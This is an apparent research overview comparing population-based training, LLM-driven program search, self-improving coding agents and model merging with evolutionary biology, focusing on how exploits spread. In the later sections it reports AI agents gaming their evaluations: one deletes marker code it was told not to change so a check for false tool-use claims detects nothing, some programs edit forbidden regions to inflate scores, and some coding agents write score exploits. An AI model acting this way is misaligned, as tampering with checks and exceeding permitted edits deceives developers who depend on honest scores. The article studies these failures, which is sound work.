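Batra and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether diversity or population size had helped. They grew the full mixture and two of the most successful strains separately, in volumes of 2 ml and 4 ml, with 20 replicates of each. Under piperacillin–tazobactam, all the single-strain populations died out, while some of the mixtures survived. Doubling the volume did not speed up adaptation to gentamicin (p = 0.59). They conclude that diversity mattered more than population size, probably because some strains benefit from living with others. But the main experiment pooled eight populations, whereas this one only doubled the volume, and a strain that they did not test alone might have survived.

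### What copied programs and models may lack

The refuge and the antibiotic pool both involve heavy mixing, but refuge moths come from plants without the toxin, while every bacterium in the pool had survived the same drug. Subpopulations in AI search resemble the pool when they share one score. An exploit, meaning a trait that raises a member's score without doing what the developer wanted, then raises the score as much after the member migrates as it did before.

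Different scores help only if the exploit costs enough under some of them. Suppose that it raises fitness by a under the usual score and lowers it by c in a share f of the population that uses another score. If the system copies whole members and mixes them thoroughly, and both effects are small, the exploit declines only when

f × c > (1 − f) × a

To be kept from spreading, an exploit with a 5% advantage in four fifths of the population must therefore have a disadvantage of more than 20% in the remaining fifth. It may have none, since a line of code that detects the test and returns a stored answer need not slow the program or harm its other work. With c = 0, even a reserve that never selects on the usual score would only slow the exploit's spread. A disadvantage can also shrink. Hernández-Navarro and colleagues note that further mutations typically reduce the fitness disadvantage of resistance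 over more than 1,000 generations, and continued training might likewise reduce the disadvantage of an exploit in a network.

Whole copying also removes the advantage of recessive resistance, because a copied exploit works at full strength. Recombination could work more like the refuge strategy if an exploit needed two separate pieces of code and neither was useful alone. While such an exploit was rare, most of its carriers' offspring would inherit an incomplete version.

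Migration rules can also block dilution. Refuge moths can mate with resistant ones without outscoring them first, but the standard island algorithm admits only higher-scoring arrivals, so honest programs cannot displace exploits that outscore them. Those exploits can still enter honest subpopulations.

The slow-migration mechanism faces similar obstacles in AI training. Resistant bacteria stay rare because they protect their sensitive rivals, but an exploit usually does nothing for programs that lack it. Collapses in the bacterial model also spare cells at random, whereas an AI system that shrinks its population would normally keep the highest scorers, including those with the exploit. Even if the system removed every program with the exploit, a language model could write the same exploit again.

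## Exchange in population-based training

Experiments with population-based training (PBT) directly measure how exchange affects neural networks, so they can test some predictions from biology and search theory. When networks often copy the current leaders, scores rise quickly at first, but the population can settle on a poor solution. Subpopulations that apply selection less often can prevent this.

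### What a copied network inherits

In population-based training (PBT), networks with poor scores copy better ones and then slightly change the copied settings. In Jaderberg and colleagues' ranking rule, the bottom fifth copies the top fifth, while later versions often use the bottom and top quarters. Every network saves its score, weights and settings where the others can read them, so no central program has to coordinate the copying.

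The score used for selection can differ from the quantity that training improves directly. Gradient descent needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the weights, but selection only needs a number to rank models by. The translation run used BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations and which ordinary training usually cannot optimise.

A toy problem shows how inherited weights help. Two learners each have two weights, x and y, which both start at 0.9, and the score is 1.2 − (x² + y²). One learner trains on a formula that ignores y, the other on a formula that ignores x. Alone, each can bring only one weight to zero, which gives a score of about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one's weights every four steps and slightly changes its direction of training, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying, which gives a learner the results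 of training under settings it may never have used.

On real tasks, copying weights and settings together worked best. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 20 agents on each of four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments. They compared PBT with random search, which tries random settings and keeps them fixed. Full PBT beat random search on every level, by 22% on average. Copying only the weights gained about 5% on average but did worse than random search on two levels. Copying only the settings did 23% worse. One plausible reason is that a learning rate that suits a well-trained network may be wrong for one that has fallen behind.

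Copying the whole package also lets one lineage replace all the others. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for an image-generation run and an Atari run. In each, every final network descended from a single initial network, although several other lineages survived for a long time before disappearing. Since each copy has only one parent, the number of founding lineages can fall but not rise.

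### Why frequent selection favours early gains

Selection can act only on the scores that networks have when copying happens. If copying happens every million training steps, a setting that helps within about a million steps spreads, even if it does harm later. Its selection coefficient s can therefore be positive over a short interval and negative over a long one.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. A lower rate lets a network settle into the nearest good solution, so its score rises soon, but the network is then less likely to leave that solution for a better one. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* describes how this can lead to "hyperparameter collapse", in which networks with low rates win, their copies inherit the low rates, and the copies that lower them further win again. In its experiments, each perturbation multiplies a setting by 0.8 or 1.25. Ten reductions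 in a row leave about a tenth of the original rate. With a round of copying every million steps, a lineage could reach that rate in 10 million steps of a billion-step run.

PBT can also lead to "diversity collapse", in which repeated copying fills the population with close relatives. If the bottom quarter of 32 networks copies the top quarter each round, a trait whose holders always rank highest spreads from one network to all 32 in about six rounds. At one round per million steps, this takes about 6 million steps.

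Both kinds of collapse are especially harmful when the task has many poor solutions that are hard to leave. In the Humanoid task, where a simulated body learns to move, one such solution is to run on one leg. Changing to a better gait lowers the reward at first, so the networks must cross a fitness valley to reach it. One PBT run on this task stopped improving after 340 million steps.

A larger population does not reliably fix the problem. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 networks than with 32, probably because the larger population found a good local solution quickly and then stopped exploring. Increasing the population from 32 to 80 helped a lot on Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, but was not enough on the two-legged Walker2D. Jaderberg and colleagues had found that very small populations also do badly. With ten networks, PBT scored below random search on two of four Atari games,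 but with 80 it scored above random search on all four.

Copying less often gives slow starters more time, but it also wastes more computing on poor networks. If copying never happens, PBT becomes random search. The best interval depends on the task, and sometimes early gains lead to better final results. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, compared five versions of PBT on image classification and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Versions that choose new settings with a statistical model tended to pursue short-term gains more. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and no version was best overall. Chebykin and colleagues also proved that, over a long run, the guarantees for the model-based versions lead towards the greedy schedule of settings, which need not be the best one.

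### Selecting for the rate of improvement

One remedy is to give subpopulations different fitness measures. Valentin Dalibard and Max Jaderberg proposed this in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (FIRE PBT, 2021). One subpopulation selects on the ordinary score and can be as greedy as standard PBT. The others select for the rate of improvement. To estimate this rate, an additional network, the evaluator, trains with the settings under test, and the settings count as promising if the evaluator's score rises quickly.

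Suppose one network scores 90 and gains one point per round, while another scores 50 and gains five. If both rates last, the second network catches up after ten rounds, but selection on the ordinary score would probably have removed it by then. If the second network instead levels off at 80, its early rate was misleading. "Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training" therefore treats it as a strong assumption that fast improvement predicts a good final result.

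FIRE PBT also needs enough networks to fill its subpopulations. In *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared six PBT methods across eight tasks, giving each method a population of only eight networks. FIRE PBT did worst, and it was still last when each older method used its best copying interval for each task. The researchers suspect that its subpopulations were too small.

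### Four subpopulations with different intervals

Multiple-Frequencies PBT (MF-PBT) lets some networks train for longer before comparing them, rather than trying to predict their long-term performance. It divides 32 networks into four subpopulations of eight, which undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Networks in all four are scored by their average reward over 512 test episodes. In a billion-step run, the fastest subpopulation goes through 1,000 rounds of selection and the slowest through 20.

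In each round, a subpopulation ranks its eight networks and divides them into four brackets of two.

1. The **winners** continue training unchanged.
2. The **survivors** also continue unchanged.
3. The networks **open to migration** face the best networks from the other three subpopulations. Each keeps its place if it scores at least as well as its challenger. Otherwise a copy of the challenger replaces it.
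4. The **losers** become copies of the winners, with slightly changed settings.

A subpopulation copies both the weights and the settings of a migrant from a slower subpopulation, because being overtaken by a slower group is a sign that the faster one has selected greedily. It copies only the weights of a migrant from a faster subpopulation and combines them with the settings of its own best network. Suppose a fast subpopulation has found a good gait but its learning rate has fallen to 0.00002, while the best network in a slow subpopulation has a rate of 0.0003. The slow subpopulation then gets the gait and continues to train it at 0.0003.

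Migrants can take at most two of the eight places in a round, so the migration rate m can reach 0.25 per round. That rate is high, but the long intervals between rounds keep the subpopulations isolated. The maximum rate per million steps is 0.25 for the fastest subpopulation but only 0.005 for the slowest. If a lineage from outside always outscored the local networks, it could fill the slowest subpopulation by the third round, 100 million steps after it first arrived. In the undivided PBT population, a similar takeover would take about 6 million steps.

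The rule makes exchange one-way only for settings. Weights can still move in either direction, and they contain what a network has learned, so the rule has limited value as a safeguard against unwanted behaviour.

### Results at two time horizons

The developers of MF-PBT compared it with PBT and random search on five tasks in Brax, a physics simulator. Each method used 32 networks and could vary the learning rate and a setting that encourages varied actions. The table gives the reward of the best network, averaged over the middle half of the results from seven random seeds.

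| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
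| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The change is clearest on Walker2D. PBT leads random search by 16% after 50 million steps but gains only 48 points over the next 950 million, while random search more than doubles its score. Random search also overtakes PBT on HalfCheetah, but PBT's early lead there is tiny. On Humanoid and Ant, random search is already ahead at 50 million steps, and on Hopper PBT stays just ahead. The evidence for a reversal over time therefore comes mainly from Walker2D, but PBT is weaker in the long run on four of the five tasks.

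MF-PBT has the highest score in every row at both horizons. Its early lead is sometimes negligible, as on Walker2D, where it leads PBT by 30 points. After a billion steps, it beats random search by 34% on Humanoid and 36% on Walker2D, and by 6% to 13% on the other tasks. At least in these tasks, the slower subpopulations improved the final result without reducing early progress.

These experiments measured reward, which also determined which networks were copied, and did not look for unwanted behaviour. A network that exploited a flaw in the simulator could receive the same reward as one that moved as intended, so the results do not show whether MF-PBT spreads such exploits more or less than PBT.

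### Which parts of the method help

The developers also removed parts of MF-PBT one at a time. They published the results as curves, which show the direction of each effect more clearly than its size.

Without migration, the four subpopulations became four separate PBT runs of eight networks each and did worse than the full method. Symmetric migration, which always copies settings along with weights, also did worse. So the method worked better when the slow subpopulations could take weights from the fast ones without always taking their settings.

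Using different intervals also mattered. When all 32 networks formed one population, the best interval was 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. Most of the slower PBT runs beat random search, so some copying was better than none. MF-PBT matched or beat the final score of each single-interval run and usually learned faster, but its results still depended on the choice of intervals. Changing them to 6, 12, 24 and 48 million steps improved its results slightly on Hopper and Walker2D but made them much worse on Humanoid.

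None of these tests compares divided and undivided populations in which every network has the same interval. The experiments support combining several intervals with limited exchange, but they do not show how much division would help by itself.

A version of PBT with backtracking stored the 16 best networks found so far and returned them to the population every 50 rounds. On Hopper, this helped PBT recover from sudden drops in performance. On Humanoid, the stored networks soon all represented the same local solution, so returning them did not restore diversity. MF-PBT did better than backtracking on both tasks.

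Exchange gave the best Humanoid network a learning-rate schedule that combined changes made in subpopulations with different intervals. Early on, the network's lineage went through a fast subpopulation, where the learning rate rose briefly and then fell. Slower subpopulations then reduced the rate gradually over a long period. Near the end, fast subpopulations cut it more sharply to refine the solution.

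### How copying spreads luck

Two networks with identical settings can end up with very different scores, because chance affects their starting weights and what they experience in training. If the scores of 32 such networks follow a bell curve, the best will be about two standard deviations above the average. PBT can copy that network, so the next training interval starts from the result of good luck in the previous one.

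Jaderberg and colleagues noted that when an agent gets lucky while exploring, its discoveries spread quickly through the population. An experiment with MF-PBT tested the effect of this spread by giving every network the same default settings and never changing them, so that only weights could spread. MF-PBT still improved performance significantly, so tuning the settings cannot explain all of its gains.

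The same test separates the two kinds of collapse. On some tasks, PBT with fixed settings did worse than 32 networks that never copied one another. Since the settings could not collapse, the likely cause is a loss of diversity among the networks. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, PBT with fixed settings beat the independent networks, but its performance fell when it also tuned the settings, so its choice of settings seems to have caused the drop.

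When an agent learns something useful by luck, copying its weights passes on the improvement. Copying an agent because of a lucky evaluation has no such benefit, since its next score is likely to be lower. In their reinforcement-learning runs, Jaderberg and colleagues scored each agent on its average reward over its last ten episodes. If 40 agents were equally good, the highest of their scores would overstate that agent's true performance by about 0.7 standard deviations of the reward from a single episode. With 32 networks and 512 episodes each, as in MF-PBT, the error would be less than 0.1 standard deviations. Jaderberg and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which let an agent copy another only if the other's rewards were significantly higher in a statistical test.

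### Later work and language models

A single population can also use several intervals in turn. Iterated PBT, a method by Chebykin and colleagues, starts by copying after every 1% of the training budget. When progress stalls, it restarts with an interval twice as long. Some networks keep a shrunken version of their old weights with random noise added, and the others start with new random weights. This gives the population a chance to leave a poor solution without losing everything it has learned.

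With eight networks, Iterated PBT clearly beat the five older versions when their intervals were untuned. When each older version used its best interval for each task, which took four runs instead of one, Iterated PBT still did significantly better than four of them and did not differ significantly from the fifth. Keeping the interval constant across restarts made Iterated PBT much worse. Chebykin and colleagues did not test MF-PBT, which they consider impractical for populations this small. In its developers' experiments, MF-PBT did much better on Humanoid with 32 networks than with 16, so the benefits of subpopulations may be hard to obtain when each network takes a lot of compute to train.

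*PopuLoRA* (2026) trains two populations of language models, teachers and students, that develop together. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so keeping many versions takes less memory. The two populations have different roles, whereas the subpopulations in MF-PBT all do the same task.

Xu and colleagues used a population of eight language models with no subpopulations, and deliberately made copying rare. A model could copy another only if it was in the bottom quarter and trailed the best model by more than 5% and by more than one standard deviation of the population's scores. It could copy one of the current leaders or an earlier saved version that had scored at least as well as the current best. If the gap was smaller, it could change only its settings.

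They compared this population with eight models that trained independently for the same length of time. In the table, "best" means the model with the highest score on the validation tasks, and all figures are percentage scores on separate test tasks.

| Test | Average, independent | Average, with copying | Best, independent | Best, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
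| Nemotron (mixed reasoning) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The average improves on every test, but a developer who needs only one model benefits less consistently. On Enigmata, the best model is hardly any better, and on the harder AppWorld test, where models write code to carry out everyday tasks, the best independent model scores highest. Most of these comparisons use one population per method. A second Nemotron population reached a similar average of 59.8%.

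Copying helped most when the initial settings were poor. On Enigmata, independent models that started with a high learning rate and other risky settings improved at first and then got much worse, ending at an average of 40.9%. With copying but no changes to the settings, the average was 70.1%, because failing models could restart from ones that were still doing well. Changing the settings as well raised it to 76.4%.

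The populations also became more uniform. In a Nemotron run with a larger model, the standard deviation among the eight test scores was 0.6 percentage points with copying and 3.4 without. Copying replaces the weakest models, which helps explain why the average rises more than the best score on three of the four tests in the table. Copying may also leave fewer alternatives if the leading lineage stops improving.

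The models in these runs kept their advantage until the end of training, after 66 hours on most tasks and 90 hours on one, without the late reversal that PBT had on Walker2D. But none of the comparisons varied the time between rounds of selection, so they do not show whether more frequent copying would have caused a collapse. They also provide little evidence about how exploits spread, because before training began, Xu and colleagues had repaired puzzle checkers that accepted rule-breaking answers.

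## Exchange in program search by language models

In program search, subpopulations exchange source code, which a language model can read, combine and rewrite. Most of the systems below copy high-scoring programs between islands, but few experiments vary only that copying. Exploits can recur without being copied between islands. In one project, language models wrote the same exploit in three separate runs.

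### The search loop

FunSearch (2024) used a language model to rewrite single functions, and found better constructions for the cap set problem in combinatorics than any known before. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later extended the approach to whole codebases. AlphaEvolve is closed-source, so other developers built open systems such as OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* describes the loop that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve share.

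1. The system picks one or more parent programs, favouring high scores.
2. It writes a prompt with the parent's code, the task and instructions for improving the code.
3. The language model replies with an edit to the code.
4. An evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program and its score, and the program can become a parent in turn.

A search repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times.

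Parent selection can strongly favor the best programs. With its standard settings, OpenEvolve draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island and 30% from the rest. In an island of five programs, the best one therefore produces 70% of the offspring and each of the others 7.5%. When CodeEvolve refines good programs, it selects each parent with a probability inversely proportional to its rank. Among ten programs, the best has a 34% chance and the worst about 3%. As in the ranking version of PBT, the size of the best program's lead doesn't affect its chance of selection.

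The language model recombines programs included in its prompt. OpenEvolve includes the three best programs and two others chosen for variety. CodeEvolve also adds a few "inspiration" programs, because mechanically splicing code often breaks it. Which code is reused depends on the model's output, so this kind of recombination has no fixed rate r.

### Island settings

OpenEvolve's standard settings use five islands in a ring, with up to five programs on each. After every 50 new programs, the system copies the top 10% of each island to its neighbours. Ten percent of five programs is half a program, so each island is unlikely to send more than one. As in DeepEvolve's ring, a program that ranks first on each island it reaches can spread to all five in two migrations, or within about 100 new programs. Runs in *Effective Harness Engineering* that used these settings produced between 87 and 4,239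 programs, enough for 1 to 84 migrations.

CodeEvolve also uses a ring and a migration rate of 10%. *CodeEvolve* recommends five islands and 200 rounds for expensive language models, and ten islands and 250 rounds for cheaper open ones. Two of the system's rules slow the spread of a successful program. A program can leave its home island only once, and the best program on an island never leaves, whereas the standard island algorithm always sends the best. A program that becomes the best on its island can therefore migrate only after another program there, possibly its own offspring, beats it. *RankEvolve* (2026), which searches for document-retrieval algorithms, sends the top programs to adjacent islands but also excludes any that have migrated before.

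CodeEvolve also deletes a migrant's link to its parent, so the migrant starts a new family tree on arrival. A developer who wanted to trace a trait across islands would need a separate log of migrations.

Many of these systems divide each island using MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as code length and keeps only the best program in each cell. A migrant can replace only the program in its own cell, so even one with a very high score leaves the other cells unchanged. Its descendants can spread to those cells only if their features differ from the migrant's. This slows takeover within an island and may prevent it.

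### Tests of islands and migration

CodeEvolve's developers ran the most direct test, comparing a ring, full connection and no migration on the task of packing 32 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Only the ring beat AlphaEvolve's score of 2.93794. On average, full connection did slightly better than no migration. The developers conclude that migration is crucial but that too much of it reduces diversity. Frahnow and Kötzing's proof may explain the ring's advantage, since in their problem a ring gives distant islands time to find the optimum before a trap reaches them.

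However, the evidence is thin. The test covers one task and one language model, and the developers published its results only as curves. The score differences are also tiny. In another comparison in the same paper, three CodeEvolve runs on this task averaged 2.93751, just below AlphaEvolve's score, and the best reached 2.93957. One good run can therefore determine whether a setting beats AlphaEvolve.

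*CodeEvolve* also tested recombination. The search beat AlphaEvolve's score when the prompt included two or three inspiration programs but no ancestors of the parent, but not when it included ancestors and no inspirations. Using both worked best. The inspirations came from the parent's own island, so this result supports combining programs but is not evidence about migration.

The best number of islands seems to depend on the task. The system in *AdaEvolve* (2026) normally adds islands during the search. With a fixed number, two islands scored higher than five at packing circles (2.619 against 2.589) but lower on a signal-processing task (0.551 against 0.609). The second difference is smaller than the reported spread of the five-island results (±0.081). Removing another component, which gives the language model new ideas when progress stalls, lowered scores on both tasks more than fixing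 the number of islands did.

*Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* tested when islands should exchange and with which other islands. In its method, each island specialises in a family of data transformations, and exchange begins when an island's own search stalls. Exchange at fixed intervals wasted transfers on islands that were still making progress. Choosing the source island at random did even worse, because unrelated transformations disrupted programs that had adapted to their own island, an effect that resembles migration load in biology.

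*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search with three islands and four later searches with nine or twelve. None of the five found the better family of solutions that the researchers already knew about. The later searches also had larger populations and more frequent migration, and most made the language model's output more random, so the effect of adding islands is unknown.

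*Effective Harness Engineering* compared OpenEvolve with a new system, Vesper, using identical island settings for both, so migration did not vary. OpenEvolve asks a language model for one edit at a time, whereas Vesper uses coding agents that can run and debug a program before submitting it. With the same language model and the same budget of 40 million tokens, Vesper's best packing of 26 circles scored 2.63599 and OpenEvolve's scored 2.54142. At least in this case, the way the language model worked on each program made a large difference that island settings cannot explain.

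### Sharing experience between lineages

Self-improving coding agents provide a larger but less controlled test of exchange. The evolving program is the agent's own code, which determines how a fixed language model uses tools and organises its work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes one such system with completely separate branches. It starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, an agent from the archive studies its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to become parents. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

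Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. A version that always modified the latest working agent did worse on both. The lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. The search could cross these small fitness valleys because the archive kept the weaker agents. But each child built only on its own parent, so a useful tool in one branch could not spread to another.

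Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let lineages share what they learn. Each round selects two parents that score well and solve a different mix of tasks from other agents. The system then pools four kinds of record from each parent:

- the changes made to its code
- its attempted solution to a task that it failed
- the log of that attempt
- the result of the attempt

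Each parent produces a child by modifying its own code and can draw on both parents' records to do so. A child can therefore rebuild a tool from the other lineage without copying the whole agent.

Weng and colleagues compared this method with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used newer language models than the original. On SWE-bench, each method produced 60 agents.

| | Separate branches | Shared experience |
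|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot score | 68.3% | 88.3% |
| Key tools in the best agent, out of nine | 5 | 8 |
| Ancestors of the best agent | 9 | 17 |
| Average rounds needed to repair a planted bug | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The clearest sign that exchange helped is that the four tools missing from the best agent in the separate-branch run existed in other branches of that run, which had no way to transfer them. Recombination solves the same problem in biology when good variants arise in rival lineages. The ancestor counts are weaker evidence, because an agent that learns from two parents in each round will naturally have more ancestors than an agent with one.

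The comparison does not isolate the effect of exchange. The two methods also choose parents differently, and the group method uses two parents at a time. Each of its children learns from two failed attempts instead of one, so some of the gain might come from extra feedback that a single lineage could also have collected. A fairer control would keep the paired parents but show each child only its own parent's records. Weng and colleagues do not report such a run.

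The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so a single test on it gives a multiple of 0.2%. The score of 71.0% fits this, but 56.7% does not. It matches 34 out of 60, and the two preliminary tests had 60 tasks in total. The gap between the methods is therefore uncertain, unless 56.7% is an average of repeated tests. Weng and colleagues also stress that the fifth-best agent with shared experience, at 58.3%, beat the best one from the separate branches, but if both were tested on those 60 tasks, that lead looks like 35 solved against 34.

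The bug-repair test is closer to a test of exchange. Weng and colleagues planted a bug in one agent and either paired it with a working agent or left it to repair itself alone. The paired agent needed one or two rounds in each of five trials, and the lone agent needed four to six. Access to a working lineage clearly helped, but the test did not measure whether the working agent's descendants acquired the bug, just how quickly it disappeared.

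### An exploit in a separate branch

Keeping branches separate does not prevent exploits. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a language model from falsely claiming to have used tools. The model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it had not run anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the scorer counted a false claim of tool use. The maximum score was 2 points.

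One agent reached 1.67 by making real improvements, such as removing invented tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the scorer had nothing left to detect. Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking" and report that it happened more often when agents could see the code that checked for invented tool use.

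The exploit scored higher than the honest solution, so the system would tend to choose it more often as a parent. If the chance of selection were exactly proportional to the score, the exploit would be 20% more likely to be chosen. With separate branches, though, only its descendants could inherit the trick. A system like that of Weng and colleagues could also show the successful code change to another lineage in the next round.

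### An exploit that displaced a sound program

The searches by Poudel and colleagues show how an exploit can become the overall winner without migrating. Their system, CacheCraft, uses OpenEvolve to evolve programs that save memory in language models. A language model stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt, which can take up a lot of memory. The programs select which tokens' results to discard, and the score measures how well the model can then answer questions about a long text.

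The longest search had 12 islands in a ring and ran for 1,500 iterations. Its programs had to discard 83% of the stored tokens. At iteration 1,073, the best program combined the same three measures of a token's importance as the researchers' own best method. It scored about 90.7 on the search's tests, close to that method's 91.2 on the full test. At iteration 1,264, a program that scored about 95.7 replaced it as the overall best. The new program had lost the final step that selects the most important tokens, so it kept all of them and matched the language model's score when nothing is discarded.

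That step was in a part of the program that the language model was not supposed to edit. Markers in the code showed the editable region, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them and the system did not reject edits elsewhere. Earlier in the same run, another edit outside the region had cut a data structure from 22 fields to five.

Poudel and colleagues report that the exploit arose on an island unrelated to the one with the sound program, and they do not report that it migrated. It took first place because the search picks the overall best program from all the islands, which requires no exchange. Copies may have spread later, since the exploit had the highest score and 236 iterations remained. The researchers say that the search did not retain the sound program, but not whether copies of the exploit displaced it on its own island. They therefore report the program from iteration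 1,073 as the result of the run.

It is also a single case. Two other long runs stalled before they had saved any results.

The same missing step appeared in two of the shorter searches, which were separate runs, so the exploit could not have migrated between them. When the researchers restored the step and tested both programs with 88% of tokens discarded, the scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 for one program and 27.0 for the other, compared with 84.6 for the researchers' own method. The exploit had given high scores to one mediocre way of ranking tokens and one very bad one. Either ranking method could have spread by hitchhiking if the system had copied the whole program to other islands.

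### Exploit rates with a shared history

Vesper is the only source here that counts how often language models write exploits. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs judged to be exploits cannot become parents. The second agent always runs on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the weaker of the two language models tested as programmers.

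In some runs, the coding agents could also search a shared database of earlier programs from all islands, with their scores, code changes and ideas for improvement. The database gives agents information but does not add programs to an island's pool of parents. Migration does, and its settings were the same in every run. The table shows the results with the detection step switched on. The best score is the higher of two runs, and the other figures are averages.

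| Language model | Shared database | Programs | Tokens per program | Exploits | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 118,800 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 70,500 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 400,100 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 465,200 | 0% | 2.61232 |

With the stronger model, the share of exploits more than doubled when agents could read the shared history. This does not establish that sharing caused the rise, because there were only two runs per condition and the agents with the database also used 41% fewer tokens per program. They may have taken more shortcuts because they spent less effort on each program, or exploits may take fewer tokens to write. Vesper is also designed to store only programs that pass the check, so agents should not have been able to read about exploits that the second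 agent had caught, though they could have learned from any that it missed.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* discusses the database only in terms of scores, where it finds no clear benefit, and does not attribute the rise to sharing. It attributes the difference in exploits between the two models to the stronger model's greater ability. The finding of zero exploits for the weaker model is less certain than it looks, because the model judged its own programs. But even with detection switched off, its highest scores were all plausible.

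Since rejected programs could not become parents, most of the exploits that Vesper caught must have been new rather than inherited. The language model therefore invented exploits at a far higher rate than the one-in-100,000 mutation rate in the earlier examples. With five islands and a migration every 50 programs, each island produces about ten programs between migrations. If each program independently has a 7.8% chance of being an exploit, an island has a 56% chance of inventing at least one before the next migrants arrive. At 16.6%, the chance is 84%. Blocking migration would do little to keep exploits off an island when the language model invents them this often.

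With detection switched off, the stronger model produced programs that scored more than ten billion. In a real packing, the circles' total area cannot exceed 1, so the sum of the 26 radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Among programs that scored 3 or less, the best scored 2.63599 both with and without the database. This equals the best score with detection on, so leaving exploits among the parents did not stop the search from finding an excellent program in at least one of the two runs. But that program may have appeared before the exploits did. The cutoff of 3 would also have missed an exploit that scored 2.7, which would have looked like a new record.

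## Model merging as recombination

In program search, a language model determines which parts of the parents' code a child inherits. Model merging instead combines the parents' weights arithmetically, without further training. It is the closest counterpart in AI search to biological recombination, so it should bring together good traits from different lineages and separate them from harmful traits inherited with them. Experiments confirm that merging can combine abilities, but it removes unwanted traits less reliably, because averaging weakens every inherited change instead of passing on some whole and dropping others.

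### Averages, arcs and task vectors

The simplest method is a weighted average. If A and B are the parents' full lists of weights and λ is the share taken from A, then

child = λA + (1 − λ)B

Spherical interpolation moves from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. The midpoint of a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 71% as long as each vector, while the arc keeps the length constant. The difference rarely matters for models with a recent common ancestor, because their weights point in almost the same direction.

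Other methods work with task vectors. A task vector τ is what fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) changed, or the fine-tuned weights minus those of the base model. The child is then

child = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

If λ₁ and λ₂ sum to 1, the merged model is a weighted average of its parents. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) draws both at random and divides them by their sum to prevent outliers among the merged weights. Larger sums add the parents' changes at closer to full strength, but changes with opposite signs still cancel. The TIES method therefore keeps only each parent's largest changes, chooses one sign for each weight and averages the changes that match it. Another method, DARE, deletes a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p).

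In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) compares averaging model weights to blending inheritance, the pre-Mendelian idea that offspring are an average of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin in 1867 that blending would halve the effect of a rare good variant at every cross. After ten generations of crossing with partners that lack a trait, recombination at r = 0.5 leaves about 0.1% of lineages with the whole trait. Averaging the parents equally instead leaves every lineage with about 0.1% of the original change in weights. Selection can multiply the rare lineages that have the whole trait, but it can barely act on a change that small.

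The halving applies to weights, and behaviour need not follow in proportion. Half a change might produce the full behaviour or none of it.

### Why the parents usually share an ancestor

Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Suppose one network's first hidden unit takes input x, its second takes y, and the network outputs the first minus the second. Another network has the two units swapped, with the signs of the output weights swapped to match, so it computes the same function. If the two networks' weights are averaged, both hidden units take half of x plus half of y, and both output weights are zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

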